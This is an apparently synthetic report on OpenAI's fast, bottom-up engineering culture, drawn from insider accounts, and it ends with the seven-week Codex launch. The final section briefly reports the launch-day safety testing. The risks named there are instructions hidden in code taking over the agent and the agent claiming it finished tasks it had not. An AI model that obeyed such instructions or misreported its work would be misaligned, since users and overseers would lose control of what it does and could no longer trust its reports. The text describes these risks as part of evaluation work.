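# OpenAI's bottom-up, fast-shipping engineering culture, as insiders describe it

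## OpenAI after ChatGPT and the people who have described working there

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. People who have worked there since say it is run in an unusual way for a technology company of its size. Staff choose and start their own projects and leaders back those that show promise, a habit insiders call "bottoms-up". Small teams take a product from first code to public launch in weeks. The company also releases its systems in steps and improves the safeguards as use reveals problems, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Some insiders credit this culture with OpenAI's success. Others, mostly people who worked on safety, think the company has outgrown it and that keeping it is now dangerous.

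For the first year after ChatGPT's launch, outsiders had very little information about how OpenAI worked. Gergely (2023) interviewed one of ChatGPT's engineering managers for the software newsletter the Pragmatic Engineer, and wrote in *Inside OpenAI* that the company had never before discussed its engineering practices. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, shared an essay of the same name by a departing engineer, Calvin French-Owen, and remarked that he had not seen its detail about the internal culture anywhere else. The public picture therefore depends on what a few people were able to see and free to say.

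### From laboratory to product company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research laboratory. Its stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It moved into products in the summer of 2020, when it had just finished training GPT-3, a large language model, and wanted outside developers to build on it through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. To do this it formed a group called Applied, made up of the engineers, designers and product managers who turn research into products. Applied later built ChatGPT.

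Evan Morikawa, the manager whom Gergely interviewed, joined in October 2020, when OpenAI had about 150 staff, nearly all of them researchers, and Applied was a handful of people. Applied had about 30 engineers in the summer of 2022, when work on ChatGPT began, and 130 by November 2023, in a company of roughly 700. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, on calv.info, French-Owen writes that the company had a little over 1,000 staff when he arrived in May 2024 and over 3,000 a year later, about twenty times as many as when Morikawa joined. By then French-Owen had been there longer than about 70 per cent of his colleagues.

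Growth on this scale changed how employees saw OpenAI. Morikawa, in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?*, still called it a research lab at its core. French-Owen compares its beginnings to Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He describes a group of scientists who happened to produce an enormously popular consumer app and then developed ambitions to sell to governments and large firms. He observed that the longer people had been there, the more they saw it as a laboratory or a non-profit with a mission. Employees' accounts of the company may therefore differ depending on when they joined.

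### Five witnesses

Morikawa was ChatGPT's first engineering manager, and in late 2023 he led about half of Applied's engineers. He was working at OpenAI when he spoke to Gergely and then, in March 2024, for LeadDev's *Evan Morikawa on how OpenAI scaled ChatGPT* (2024).

French-Owen had founded a company before joining OpenAI, and he wrote his essay three weeks after leaving. Willison's post is dated 15 July 2025, which puts French-Owen's departure in late June. French-Owen spent his last three months there on the launch of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most of the best-known details about how the company launches products come from those months.

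Jan Leike worked on alignment, research on making AI systems act as people intend. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the "superalignment" team, which OpenAI formed in 2023 to find ways to control systems far more intelligent than humans. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike said publicly that safety had come to rank behind new products (Fortune, 2024).

David Robinson led the writing of system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major models. According to The Indian Express, he spent three and a half years at the company, oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards must be in place. He resigned in 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic arguing that the company's habit of solving problems as they arise no longer suits the systems it builds.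 Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the essay at length.

The last of the five, Bradley Bernard, writes software for iOS. He joined in January 2026, well over a year after the other four.

| Witness | Work at OpenAI | Saw at first hand | Did not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Morikawa | Engineering manager in Applied; joined October 2020; spoke in 2023 and 2024 | Applied's growth from a handful of people; how the ChatGPT team built and released features | Anything later than his interviews |
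| Jan Leike | Head of alignment research; left May 2024 | Long-term safety research and its standing inside the company | Every launch after May 2024, Codex included |
| Calvin French-Owen | Engineer, May 2024 to June 2025 | Product engineering, and one launch from start to finish | The company before 2024; the detail of most other teams' work |
| David Robinson | Led safety reports for three and a half years; left 2026 | The safety paperwork for 12 launches; the drafting of the Preparedness Framework | The writing of the code, except through colleagues |
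| Bradley Bernard | iOS engineer from January 2026 | An engineer's daily work in 2026 | Everything before 2026, including the ChatGPT and Codex launches |

The gaps in the last column exist partly because OpenAI is, by French-Owen's account, very secretive. He could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. The company split its Slack, the chat system it runs on, into several workspaces with different permissions, and guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to staff. An ordinary engineer could therefore know his own project thoroughly but know no more about other projects than the press had reported.

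Robinson saw many launches, but only from one side. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his team's job was to turn what the model builders knew into documents that outsiders could follow. French-Owen saw a single launch from inside the team that built it, and his account of it mentions no safety testing. He may have left that work to others, so readers can conclude little from the omission.

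Other former employees have spoken too, on narrower matters or in less detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) covers Zoë Hitzig, who resigned through an essay in the New York Times in February 2026. She wrote about OpenAI's advertising plan and whether ChatGPT might manipulate its users, which has little to do with how engineers work. Jacob Coxon said in September 2026 that the AI companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. His three years of research covered both OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), so his complaint is hard to attribute to either company.

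### What leavers could say before and after May 2024

For several years, OpenAI's exit paperwork gave departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, published its terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Vox, 17 May 2024). Employees who signed promised never to criticise the company, to keep its confidences, and not even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the ownership shares they had already earned. At a private company such as OpenAI, this equity can be worth far more than the salary, and Piper thought it likely to run to millions of dollars. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but it is unusual to put equity that employees have already earned at risk.

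The exit terms came to light because people noticed how little departing employees were saying. Sutskever and Leike had resigned within days of a product launch, and Leike at first said only that he had resigned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and he publicly confirmed that doing so meant giving up what would probably have been a very large sum. Leike explained why he had left on the morning of 17 May, the day Piper's story appeared and before OpenAI had promised to change anything. One reason to take his criticism seriously is that a departing employee could still have lost a fortune for speaking out at that point.

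OpenAI first said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company told her this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity but said he had not known about it. Vox then obtained a large set of internal documents. According to Gizmodo's summary, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that threatened leavers' equity, though Altman's signature does not settle whether he had read the clause. One separation letter in the set gave leavers 60 days to sign a release or lose their units, and in two cases the company's offer lapsed after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

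On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipients had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company also said it would not enforce the promise not to criticise it and would remove the clause from its standard exit papers, and it apologised for acting so late. If the letter is accurate, Kokotajlo never lost his units, but he had believed he would, which is enough for such a threat to work.

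The release did not cover former employees whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg therefore reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) that "a majority" of past employees had been released. The names of those still bound are not public, and those people might be unable to mention their agreements.

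Ordinary confidentiality duties also remained after the change. When Kokotajlo and others published a warning about the industry in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the specific allegations thin and suggested that agreements staff sign as a condition of working at OpenAI may have forbidden them to say more. Whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged people from taking concerns to regulators, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August.

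French-Owen, Robinson and Hitzig all left after the reform, so they wrote under lighter constraints than anyone who left before it. They still could not publish trade secrets, and French-Owen tells his readers not to expect any.

### How far to trust each kind of account

The accounts are essays by people describing their own work, interviews, and press reports that rely on unnamed sources, and each kind has its own weaknesses.

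An essay such as French-Owen's is more credible because it gives names, dates and numbers that former colleagues could contradict, but its author chooses the subject and the tone. French-Owen left on good terms, thanks some thirty people by name and writes that the quality of the work may draw him back, so he has a reason to be kind. Former employees may also still own shares, which gain value when the company looks good. His less flattering remarks, about duplicated code and tests that broke too often, are therefore among the more dependable things he wrote. Robinson has the opposite incentives. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian article that draws on Business Insider, reports that he hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, and that critics have accused some departing AI staff of resigning as part of a coordinated campaign. The people they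 accused deny it, and Robinson says the decision to speak was entirely his own. In WBOI's radio piece *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he acknowledged that OpenAI's approach had worked well while its products were chatbots, which suggests that he was trying to be fair.

Interviews with current staff need the most discounting for tone. A manager who explains his employer's methods on the record normally has its consent, and the interview also helps attract recruits. The six reasons Morikawa gave Gergely for OpenAI's speed are all strengths. The problems mentioned in such interviews tend to be ones that come with success. A later Pragmatic Engineer piece with OpenAI's engineers, for example, dwells on shortages of computing capacity and large numbers of new users. But these interviews are probably the best evidence on plain matters of fact, such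 as when a team formed or how many engineers it had, because the speaker knew the answer and had no motive to distort it. Company statements need similar handling. OpenAI told Robinson that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The first claim is an interested party's judgement, but outsiders can check the second against events.

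Reports from unnamed insiders cover things that essays and interviews do not, but each claim has to be assessed separately. Willison (2023) reproduces a press account of the day ChatGPT launched, which says that many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. This is the most serious claim in the passage, and no named witness supports it. The account also describes a betting pool on the number of first-week users, in which the highest guess was 100,000, but this rests on one employee's memory. Anyone can look up the public statement by OpenAI's president that ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Similarly, in Tech Brew's later summary of a New Yorker investigation, OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to the superalignment team was public, but the finding that the team received only 1 or 2 per cent rests on the magazine's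 own reporting.

French-Owen writes that there is "no single OpenAI experience" and that some teams sprint all the time, others look after long training runs, and others keep a steady pace. Insiders' accounts, including his, are therefore more reliable about their own teams than about the company as a whole. A statement about 2023 may also no longer hold, because the organisation is now more than four times the size.

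French-Owen admired the pace of work and Robinson came to fear it, but both describe teams sprinting to launch, so the speed is not seriously in doubt. Over 3,000 people worked at OpenAI by mid-2025, and very few have written about it, mostly those who loved the place or left it alarmed. The silence of the rest is poor evidence that they were content. Those who left before May 2024 may have had to stay silent to keep their shares.

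## How work is chosen and coordinated without a central plan

Soon after joining OpenAI in May 2024, French-Owen asked his new colleagues for the next quarter's roadmap and was told that it "doesn't exist", though he notes in his essay on calv.info that the company now has one. Technology companies with a thousand staff usually set such a plan every few months and assign people and money to match, but he found that OpenAI relied on people starting projects themselves. He explains that good ideas can come from anyone there and that nobody can tell beforehand which will pay off, so the company let its direction emerge from results, especially in research.

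### From a prototype to a staffed project

French-Owen says an idea usually begins with one person or a handful who build a rough version without asking permission. Researchers have the most freedom to do this. Andrey, who led the Codex project, used to tell him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive" who picks a problem, works on it and sees how it turns out. A manager who wants a researcher to work on a different problem has to make it interesting. French-Owen calls this "nerd-sniping", slang for giving a clever person a puzzle they can't leave alone.

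If a prototype shows promise, colleagues form a team around it. Leaders back the project later, and French-Owen says the company then commits to it fully. Codex developed in roughly this way. By February 2025 staff were using several in-house coding tools, and French-Owen guesses that three or four prototypes of Codex were in circulation before the company decided to push for a launch. Two teams then merged, a process he calls slightly chaotic, and built the product in a seven-week sprint.

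He does not say who judged the prototypes, what the criteria were, or what happened to the people whose versions lost. He thinks that the best ideas tend to win at OpenAI, and that leaders have risen there by having ideas and carrying them out, with less need than elsewhere to present well or play politics. He may be right, but he worked on a project that won. In a footnote, he says this was starting to change because OpenAI had begun to hire many of its senior leaders from outside.

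Model training narrows ideas in a similar way. Most start as small experiments, in which a researcher adjusts the training method or the mix of data, and the promising ones go into a larger run. French-Owen highly praises the few research managers who can see the connections between many separate efforts and combine them in one big model. This coordination is necessary because a researcher can start an experiment alone, but everyone's work has to fit into the same large model.

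Staff can move between teams quickly. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, it asked the ChatGPT team's managers, and two people arrived the next day, without waiting for a quarterly staffing review. French-Owen gives this as an example of how fluid the teams were. However, the company had already decided to launch Codex, and an engineer with an unproven prototype might have waited longer for help.

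The same rule applied to technical decisions. OpenAI had no central committee for the overall design of its software, and the team that planned to do the work normally decided how to do it. French-Owen sums this up as "code wins". A group with running code is in a stronger position than a group with a better design on paper.

Engineers have the most freedom at the start of a project, when it needs little beyond their time. French-Owen writes that nearly every other expense is negligible next to the cost of GPUs, the chips that train and run the models. One niche feature of Codex cost as much in GPUs as the whole infrastructure of Segment, the data company where he had worked before. So an engineer can build a prototype on his own initiative, but somebody has to grant him the chips before he can offer it to millions of users. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 podcast interview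 with Kantrowitz, Brockman said that deciding how to share out computing power was causing more and more pain inside the company.

### How ChatGPT began

In Morikawa's account of 2022, leaders played a larger part from the beginning. He told Gergely that a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room that summer and began trying out product ideas with Brockman, the company's president and co-founder. The group got its own codebase and server cluster, separate from those shared by Applied's other products. Everyone on it worked in the office, with the seats rearranged so that they sat together. Morikawa and Applied's other leaders did this to recreate the conditions of a company in its first year. They had done the same for the first version of the API in 2020, and he expected to repeat the pattern, which he called a "fractal startup", for every new kind of product.

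This is bottom-up in a weaker sense than French-Owen's. Morikawa's group could choose what to build, but managers had created the group, and it included a founder, Greg Brockman. Engineers did not need to ask permission to try an idea because Brockman, who could have refused it, was working beside them.

ChatGPT's team also chose between options by asking which felt like it brought the company closer to AGI, and Morikawa saw the team reject plenty of ideas as a result. The question is vague, and a persuasive person could probably argue that most projects qualify. Still, Morikawa said the mission kept the team focused, and that this focus accounted for much of its speed.

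According to a written summary of a February 2024 podcast, Logan Kilpatrick, then OpenAI's head of developer relations, said that the company set goals for the half-year and the quarter and revised them as the field changed, guided by principles such as progress towards AGI and a reliable API. Three months later, French-Owen heard that no roadmap existed. Both accounts can be true, because a company can set a goal, such as more developers using the API, without listing what it will build to get there. Kilpatrick also worked in a part of the company that dealt with customers, who like to know what is coming, while French-Owen found the lack of planning strongest in research.

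### Coordination by Slack

Without a shared plan, people at OpenAI learn what their colleagues are doing through Slack. French-Owen received about ten emails in his whole time there. He found Slack very distracting for anyone disorganised, but workable for people who chose their channels and notifications carefully. Kilpatrick praised Slack and thought it could get people on different teams to agree faster than meeting in person.

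Leaders take part in the channels too. French-Owen saw Altman, Brockman and other executives join in regularly, and he says none of them was absent. *Six Months @ OpenAI*, which an employee posted in April 2026, gives the same impression after the company had grown much larger. It reports that executives answer Slack messages the same day and that people can "just ship things" without anyone standing in their way. The post is short and entirely admiring, so it is better evidence that the habit survived than that it works well.

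Executives who read and comment on work in progress have some of the influence that a plan would give them. They can encourage a project, or ask a question that ends it, long before any formal decision. Neither French-Owen nor the 2026 post gives an example, so it is unclear how often this happens. But this influence would help explain how a company with so little planning can change direction "on a dime", as French-Owen says.

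OpenAI also names one person, the directly responsible individual (DRI), to answer for a piece of work. Gergely Orosz spoke to two of the company's engineering leaders for *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (2025), and he lists heavy use of DRIs among the reasons OpenAI keeps launching so quickly. Another reason he lists is that engineers, researchers, designers and product managers often do parts of one another's jobs. These blurred roles make it easy to assume that someone else is handling a problem, and naming a DRI addresses that.

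Some direction comes from outside the company. French-Owen says OpenAI pays close attention to X (formerly Twitter), and that if a post about the company goes viral, somebody there will probably read it and take it into account. A friend of his joked that "this company runs on twitter vibes". Analysts still measured usage, growth and retention, but French-Owen thought the mood on X counted just as much. Following X gives staff a quick sense of what users think, but it also favours the concerns of people on X, and a typical ChatGPT user has probably never posted there.

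OpenAI's secrecy makes it harder to coordinate in open channels, because separate Slack workspaces limit what any one person can find out. The company has reason to be secretive, since a careless code change can reveal a launch to people on X who, French-Owen says, run automated programs that watch OpenAI's products for signs of unannounced features. But the separate workspaces could also keep two teams from discovering that they are building the same thing. French-Owen initially worked on an internal tool much like ChatGPT Connectors, the feature that links ChatGPT to a user's other services, while another team was working on Connectors. He attributes such overlaps to the bias for action and does not blame secrecy.

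### Where it breaks

The most obvious drawback is duplicated work. French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries, or packages of reusable code, for jobs such as managing queues of tasks or running an "agent loop", the code that lets a model take an action and use the result to choose the next one. Coding styles also varied, and nobody enforced a common one across the company. The code included libraries that engineers with ten years at Google had designed for enormous numbers of users, as well as throwaway notebooks by researchers who had just finished their doctorates.

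Brockman confirmed part of this almost a year later. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had several slightly different versions of the layer that connects a model to tools and to information about the user, and that it was merging them into one. He now considered this layer more important than the app built on top of it. The duplication had continued after French-Owen left the company, and leaders had taken on the job of ending it.

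Duplicating work has some benefits. Three or four attempts at Codex gave the company several chances to find a good design, and a few engineers' time costs little compared with GPUs. Duplication causes more trouble later, when six libraries each need repairs and newcomers have to guess which one to use.

The second drawback, according to French-Owen, is that a problem researchers consider boring or "solved" probably will not get worked on. A story from the engineers suggests that something similar can happen in product work. When OpenAI launched image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025, far more people used it than the company had expected, and its databases came under strain. Srinivas Narayanan, a vice-president of engineering, told Orosz that a group formed on the spot and worked through the night to make the code use fewer resources, and found database requests that were doing unnecessary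 things. Engineers also had a plan to separate some servers and a database that ChatGPT shared with other products, and they hurried to finish it once the surge had begun.

Narayanan presents this as an example of initiative, and it is one. It also suggests that the cleanup had waited until an emergency made it interesting. However, the same engineers say that months of earlier work separating systems and testing them under load, which is also dull, had prevented major outages. So engineers tend to put off dull work, but there are plenty of exceptions.

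Brockman unintentionally gave a better example of the harm this tendency can do. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had long had the best results in programming competitions, but that the company had invested less in making them useful on the messy code that real businesses have. It became serious about this only around the middle of 2025, and he admitted that it had fallen behind. Competition problems are well defined and scored, while fixing a model's behaviour in messy code is slow and unglamorous, so French-Owen's rule would predict that the competition work got done first. Brockman does not blame the culture, and the competition results may have been easier to measure.

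Scattered attention is the third cost, and the one OpenAI's leaders have conceded most openly. French-Owen, who admired the company's ambition, wrote that it wanted to compete at once in its API, research tools, hardware, coding agents, image generation and other fields it had not announced. By March 2026 its leadership thought that launching as many products as possible at once had left it vulnerable, according to the news site The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) reports that Altman told TIME in August that the company had made missteps in its product direction and fallen behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

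The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *22 March 2026*, was less sure that spreading across so many projects had been a mistake. He saw the previous year's projects, which included two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, advertising and medical research, as experiments in finding something that rivals could not easily copy. If he is right, OpenAI was treating products the way its researchers treat ideas, and always expected to cut most of them.

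### Orders from the top

According to French-Owen, OpenAI set a goal in November 2024 of launching a coding agent in 2025. He does not say who set the goal or when work on each of the rival prototypes began, so some may predate it. But by the time the team pushed for a launch, OpenAI had already decided to have a coding agent, and staff were competing over which prototype it would be.

The "code red" of December 2025 was a much blunter order. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that Altman had sent staff a memo on Monday 1 December calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and telling them to delay other work. Google had released a strong new model, Gemini 3, two weeks earlier. Three executives have since spoken about the order under their own names, so there is no real doubt that it happened. Nolan's *OpenAI COO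 Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (2025) reported the view of Lightcap, then chief operating officer. Altman discussed the order on a podcast, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, discussed it with Bloomberg.

The memo's details come from press summaries. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* relays the Wall Street Journal's account that Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions, and that the company arranged daily calls and temporarily moved people between teams. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI delayed advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. The order ran for eight weeks. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*, reports that insiders described the mood as focused but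 not panicked. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said the extra resources had helped OpenAI release its next model, GPT-5.2, sooner, but denied that the model was a reply to Google.

OpenAI's leaders regularly declare a "code red." In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Chen confirmed that they had used the phrase before, and that it explicitly means staff should drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal. Altman said that one had followed the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek earlier in 2025, and he expected to declare one or perhaps two a year for a long time. French-Owen was working at OpenAI during the DeepSeek episode but does not mention a code red in his essay. It may not have reached his team, or he may have thought of it as one of the sudden changes of direction that he admired.

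Even then, Altman chose the product and the qualities to improve but left his engineers to work out how. According to Bloomberg, he did not say exactly which fixes should come first.

The orders of 2026 went further, because they closed projects for good. In March Simo told a company-wide meeting that leaders were deciding which areas to cut back to concentrate on coding and business customers, according to *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (Arámburo, 2026), a Reuters report based on the Wall Street Journal's account. OpenAI declined to comment. Simo said that staff must not miss the moment because they were "distracted by side quests", a video-game term for optional missions. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) repeated the remark a few weeks later without citing another outlet. By then OpenAI had cancelled Sora, its video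 generator, which bore out the report. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, learned of the cancellation as he arrived at the company's offices to interview the leaders of Codex, which was to receive the freed resources.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI could not focus on everything and had ranked its possible applications, a defense of the decision that would once have sounded strange at a bottom-up company. The top two were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its user, and he said OpenAI lacked the computing power to support even those fully. Sora used a different kind of model from the GPT series, and he thought OpenAI could not sustain both. He pointed out that random vectors add up to zero, meaning that people who push in every direction cancel one another out. He also spoke of a roadmap, though he seems to have meant the upcoming models rather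 than a schedule for the whole company.

OpenAI continued to narrow its focus. In November, Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* summarised a Fortune report that OpenAI had broken up its robotics team and divided the staff between research and Applied. OpenAI said robotics was still part of its long-term strategy and that the change would speed it up. According to the same report, Altman had again urged employees to give up side quests.

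On 3 December 2026, Brockman sent staff a memo on how to choose their work. Bloomberg saw the memo, and *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes it. The company's most important measure would be "time-discounted revenue", which counts money that arrives soon for more than the same amount later. Brockman asked staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and to stop chasing proxies such as weekly users. He asked them to plan about six months ahead, because he considered two years too long in AI. He also warned that investors would look harder at OpenAI's finances as it prepared to sell shares to the public. He made an exception for some long-term bets, such as drug development, and for keeping the company's reasoning models at the frontier.

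Set side by side, the statements show a steady change in what a project has to prove.

| When | Who | Test for what to build | Plan the speaker describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Morikawa | Does it bring OpenAI closer to AGI? | The company's mission, which leaders invoked at almost every all-staff meeting |
| February 2024 | Kilpatrick | Does it serve AGI, or keep the API reliable? | Goals for the half-year and quarter, open to revision |
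| July 2025 | French-Owen | Does a prototype show promise? | No roadmap for the quarter when he arrived in 2024; one by the time he wrote |
| April 2026 | Brockman | Does it serve one of two top applications and the GPT models? | A ranked list of applications and a roadmap of models |
| December 2026 | Brockman | Will it bring in revenue soon? | Six months ahead |

Part of the change comes from who is speaking. Morikawa and French-Owen were describing daily work, while Brockman was announcing strategy, which tends to sound more orderly than the work it is meant to direct. *Six Months @ OpenAI* found very few new projects in the same month that Brockman described his ranked list. Staff may also go on building whatever looks promising, as before, and add a revenue estimate afterwards.

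The label "bottom-up" fits how ideas arise at OpenAI and how teams settle technical questions, but it has never been a good description of how the company divides its computing power or decides which products to keep. Since late 2025, leaders have exercised their control over computing power and products more often and more openly. The Brockman memo is the first of their orders to apply from the moment someone has an idea. If staff take it literally, a person with a promising prototype and no customers in view must now justify the project before starting.

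### Safety tasks without a volunteer

French-Owen's remark about boring work plausibly applies to safety, though he does not make that connection himself. Some safety work attracts volunteers because it is an absorbing puzzle, such as finding a new way to trick a model into breaking its rules. Other safety work is repetitive, such as rerunning last month's tests on a slightly altered model, checking that a filter still works after another team has changed the code around it, and writing down the results so that outsiders can follow them. If OpenAI chose all its work as French-Owen says it chooses research, the repetitive tasks would be neglected first, and few people would notice until something went wrong.

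Duplicated code would make the slippage worse. An agent loop is a natural place for a safeguard, such as a rule that the agent must ask its user before deleting files. With half a dozen loops in use, engineers have to add the rule to each one and keep it working there. The single shared layer that Brockman described should make this much easier, but a mistake in it would reach every product at once.

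Secrecy could also matter, since testers cannot volunteer for a project in a workspace they cannot open. The unconfirmed story that some safety staff missed the launch of ChatGPT would fit this.

OpenAI assigns some safety work instead of leaving it all to volunteers. French-Owen reports that many people were developing safety systems, and that safety was more of a concern inside the company than its critics suppose. He saw more of them working on practical dangers, such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model will read), than on the possibility that an AI might seek power for itself. Robinson's team had a standing duty to produce a report for each major launch, whether or not anyone found the work exciting. Because everyone is free to start projects, an engineer who spots a danger can also build a test for it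 without waiting for a manager to agree.

The superalignment team is harder to explain under either view. Sutskever and Leike wanted to do the work. If the New Yorker is right that their team received far less computing power than OpenAI had promised, a decision by the leaders stopped them, and more enthusiasm from below would not have helped. For safety research that needs many GPUs, this case is probably a better guide than French-Owen's rule about boredom.

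In his memo, Brockman objected to weekly users as a measure because they produce revenue only after a second step. Most safety tests are several steps further from revenue. A safety team can correctly argue that an accident would be ruinous for a company about to go public, but the argument depends on a loss that may never happen. Constantin reports that Brockman singled out drug development and reasoning models as long-term investments to protect. Safety research is not among them, though he may have thought it too obvious to mention.

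Work that nobody would choose to do therefore depends on a team assigned to it. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded one such team in July, the preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

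## How a small team launches a product in weeks

Once OpenAI commits to a project, a small team tries to get it to users within weeks. Insiders have described the launch of Codex, on 16 May 2025, in the most detail. French-Owen writes on calv.info that the team went from the first line of code to the launch in seven weeks, and that he had never seen an organisation of any size work so fast. Readers can check much of his account against two documents OpenAI published on launch day and later interviews with the team.

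### From the goal to the morning of the launch

The idea came well before the seven weeks of work. French-Owen dates the goal of launching a coding agent to November 2024, and *How Codex is built* (Orosz, 2026) traces it to Altman and Brockman, who wanted an autonomous software engineer to work alongside OpenAI's own teams. By February 2025, employees were using several in-house tools heavily, and other companies were releasing more coding products. OpenAI then brought in people who had built earlier prototypes and, according to Orosz, gave two teams different parts of the problem. One team made Codex CLI, which runs on the programmer's own computer and which OpenAI announced in April. The other made a version inside ChatGPT that runs on OpenAI's servers.

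French-Owen's seven weeks cover only the ChatGPT version. He came back early from paternity leave to work on it, and a week later two teams merged and the sprint began. The first code would date from about 28 March, seven weeks before 16 May. French-Owen doesn't name the teams that merged and Orosz doesn't mention a merger, so they may not be the two teams in Orosz's account.

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) gives an idea of how much the team had to build. A user typed a coding task into ChatGPT, and the system opened a container, a sealed-off workspace on a server, with a copy of the user's code inside. The agent edited files and ran tests there for one to 30 minutes, then displayed its changes and a log of the commands it had run. The user could turn the result into a pull request, a proposed change that the owners of a codebase can accept or reject. The team wrote the software that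 runs the containers, sped up the downloading of large codebases, trained a model specially for editing code, and made the system handle the many operations of Git, which programmers use to track changes.

The night before Codex launched, five people stayed until 4 a.m. to deploy the finished code. Codex depended on OpenAI's main monolith, a single large program that runs many functions, and installing a new version of it took several hours. The five returned to the office for the 8 a.m. announcement and livestream, when the team turned on the feature flags, the switches that make a finished feature visible to users. Traffic began immediately.

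### What the seven weeks leave out

French-Owen counted about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and one product manager. That makes 17 people and, over seven weeks, 119 person-weeks, including 56 from the engineers. The real total is probably higher, because he thanks 19 members of the core team by name. With him, there may have been 20 people, or 140 person-weeks if all of them stayed throughout. The weeks were also long. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and on most weekends. If everyone averaged 70 hours a week, which is only a guess, the 119 person-weeks would equal about 208 40-hour weeks, or four years of full-time work for one person.

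Four years is still very little for a product of this kind, but that figure counts only 17 people and leaves out many others. French-Owen acknowledges this in a footnote that credits OpenAI's container service, its reinforcement learning teams (who train models by rewarding good results), the staff who collect data from human graders, and the general infrastructure group. The figure also excludes the people who trained o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and adapted to make codex-1, the model inside Codex. Nor does it include the months that colleagues spent on earlier prototypes.

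The sprint also stopped short of a full release. French-Owen describes the product as "freely available" after seven weeks, but on 16 May OpenAI offered it only to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. Willison (2025) pointed out that day in *OpenAI Codex* that an individual needed the Pro plan at $200 a month, and that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan had to wait. They got access on 3 June, nearly ten weeks after the first code was written. French-Owen also lists internet access among the things the team built, but the agent could not go online while working until 3 June, when OpenAI let users turn that on. He may mean a feature the team had built but held back, or the internet access that containers had during set-up, before the agent took over.

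Codex CLI, the version for programmers' own computers, needed a lot of work after its release. Willison (2025) noted in August that the newest version had replaced all of the original TypeScript code with Rust. The team made that change within about four months of announcing the tool.

French-Owen's account of the launch doesn't mention safety testing, but OpenAI did a fair amount. Its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), published on launch day, covers four risks specific to the product: users asking for malicious software, instructions hidden in a codebase taking over the agent, the agent making mistakes, and the agent reporting that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

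Staff wrote a more detailed policy on malicious software, along with new training examples. When they then tested codex-1, it refused 97 per cent of a large set of machine-generated requests and 98 per cent of a smaller set chosen by policy experts. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model refused legitimate requests by mistake, which matters to programmers whose ordinary work can resemble an attack. Staff also built two monitors to catch forbidden requests after launch, and new tests of whether the model would follow hidden instructions. It ignored them 98 per cent of the time.

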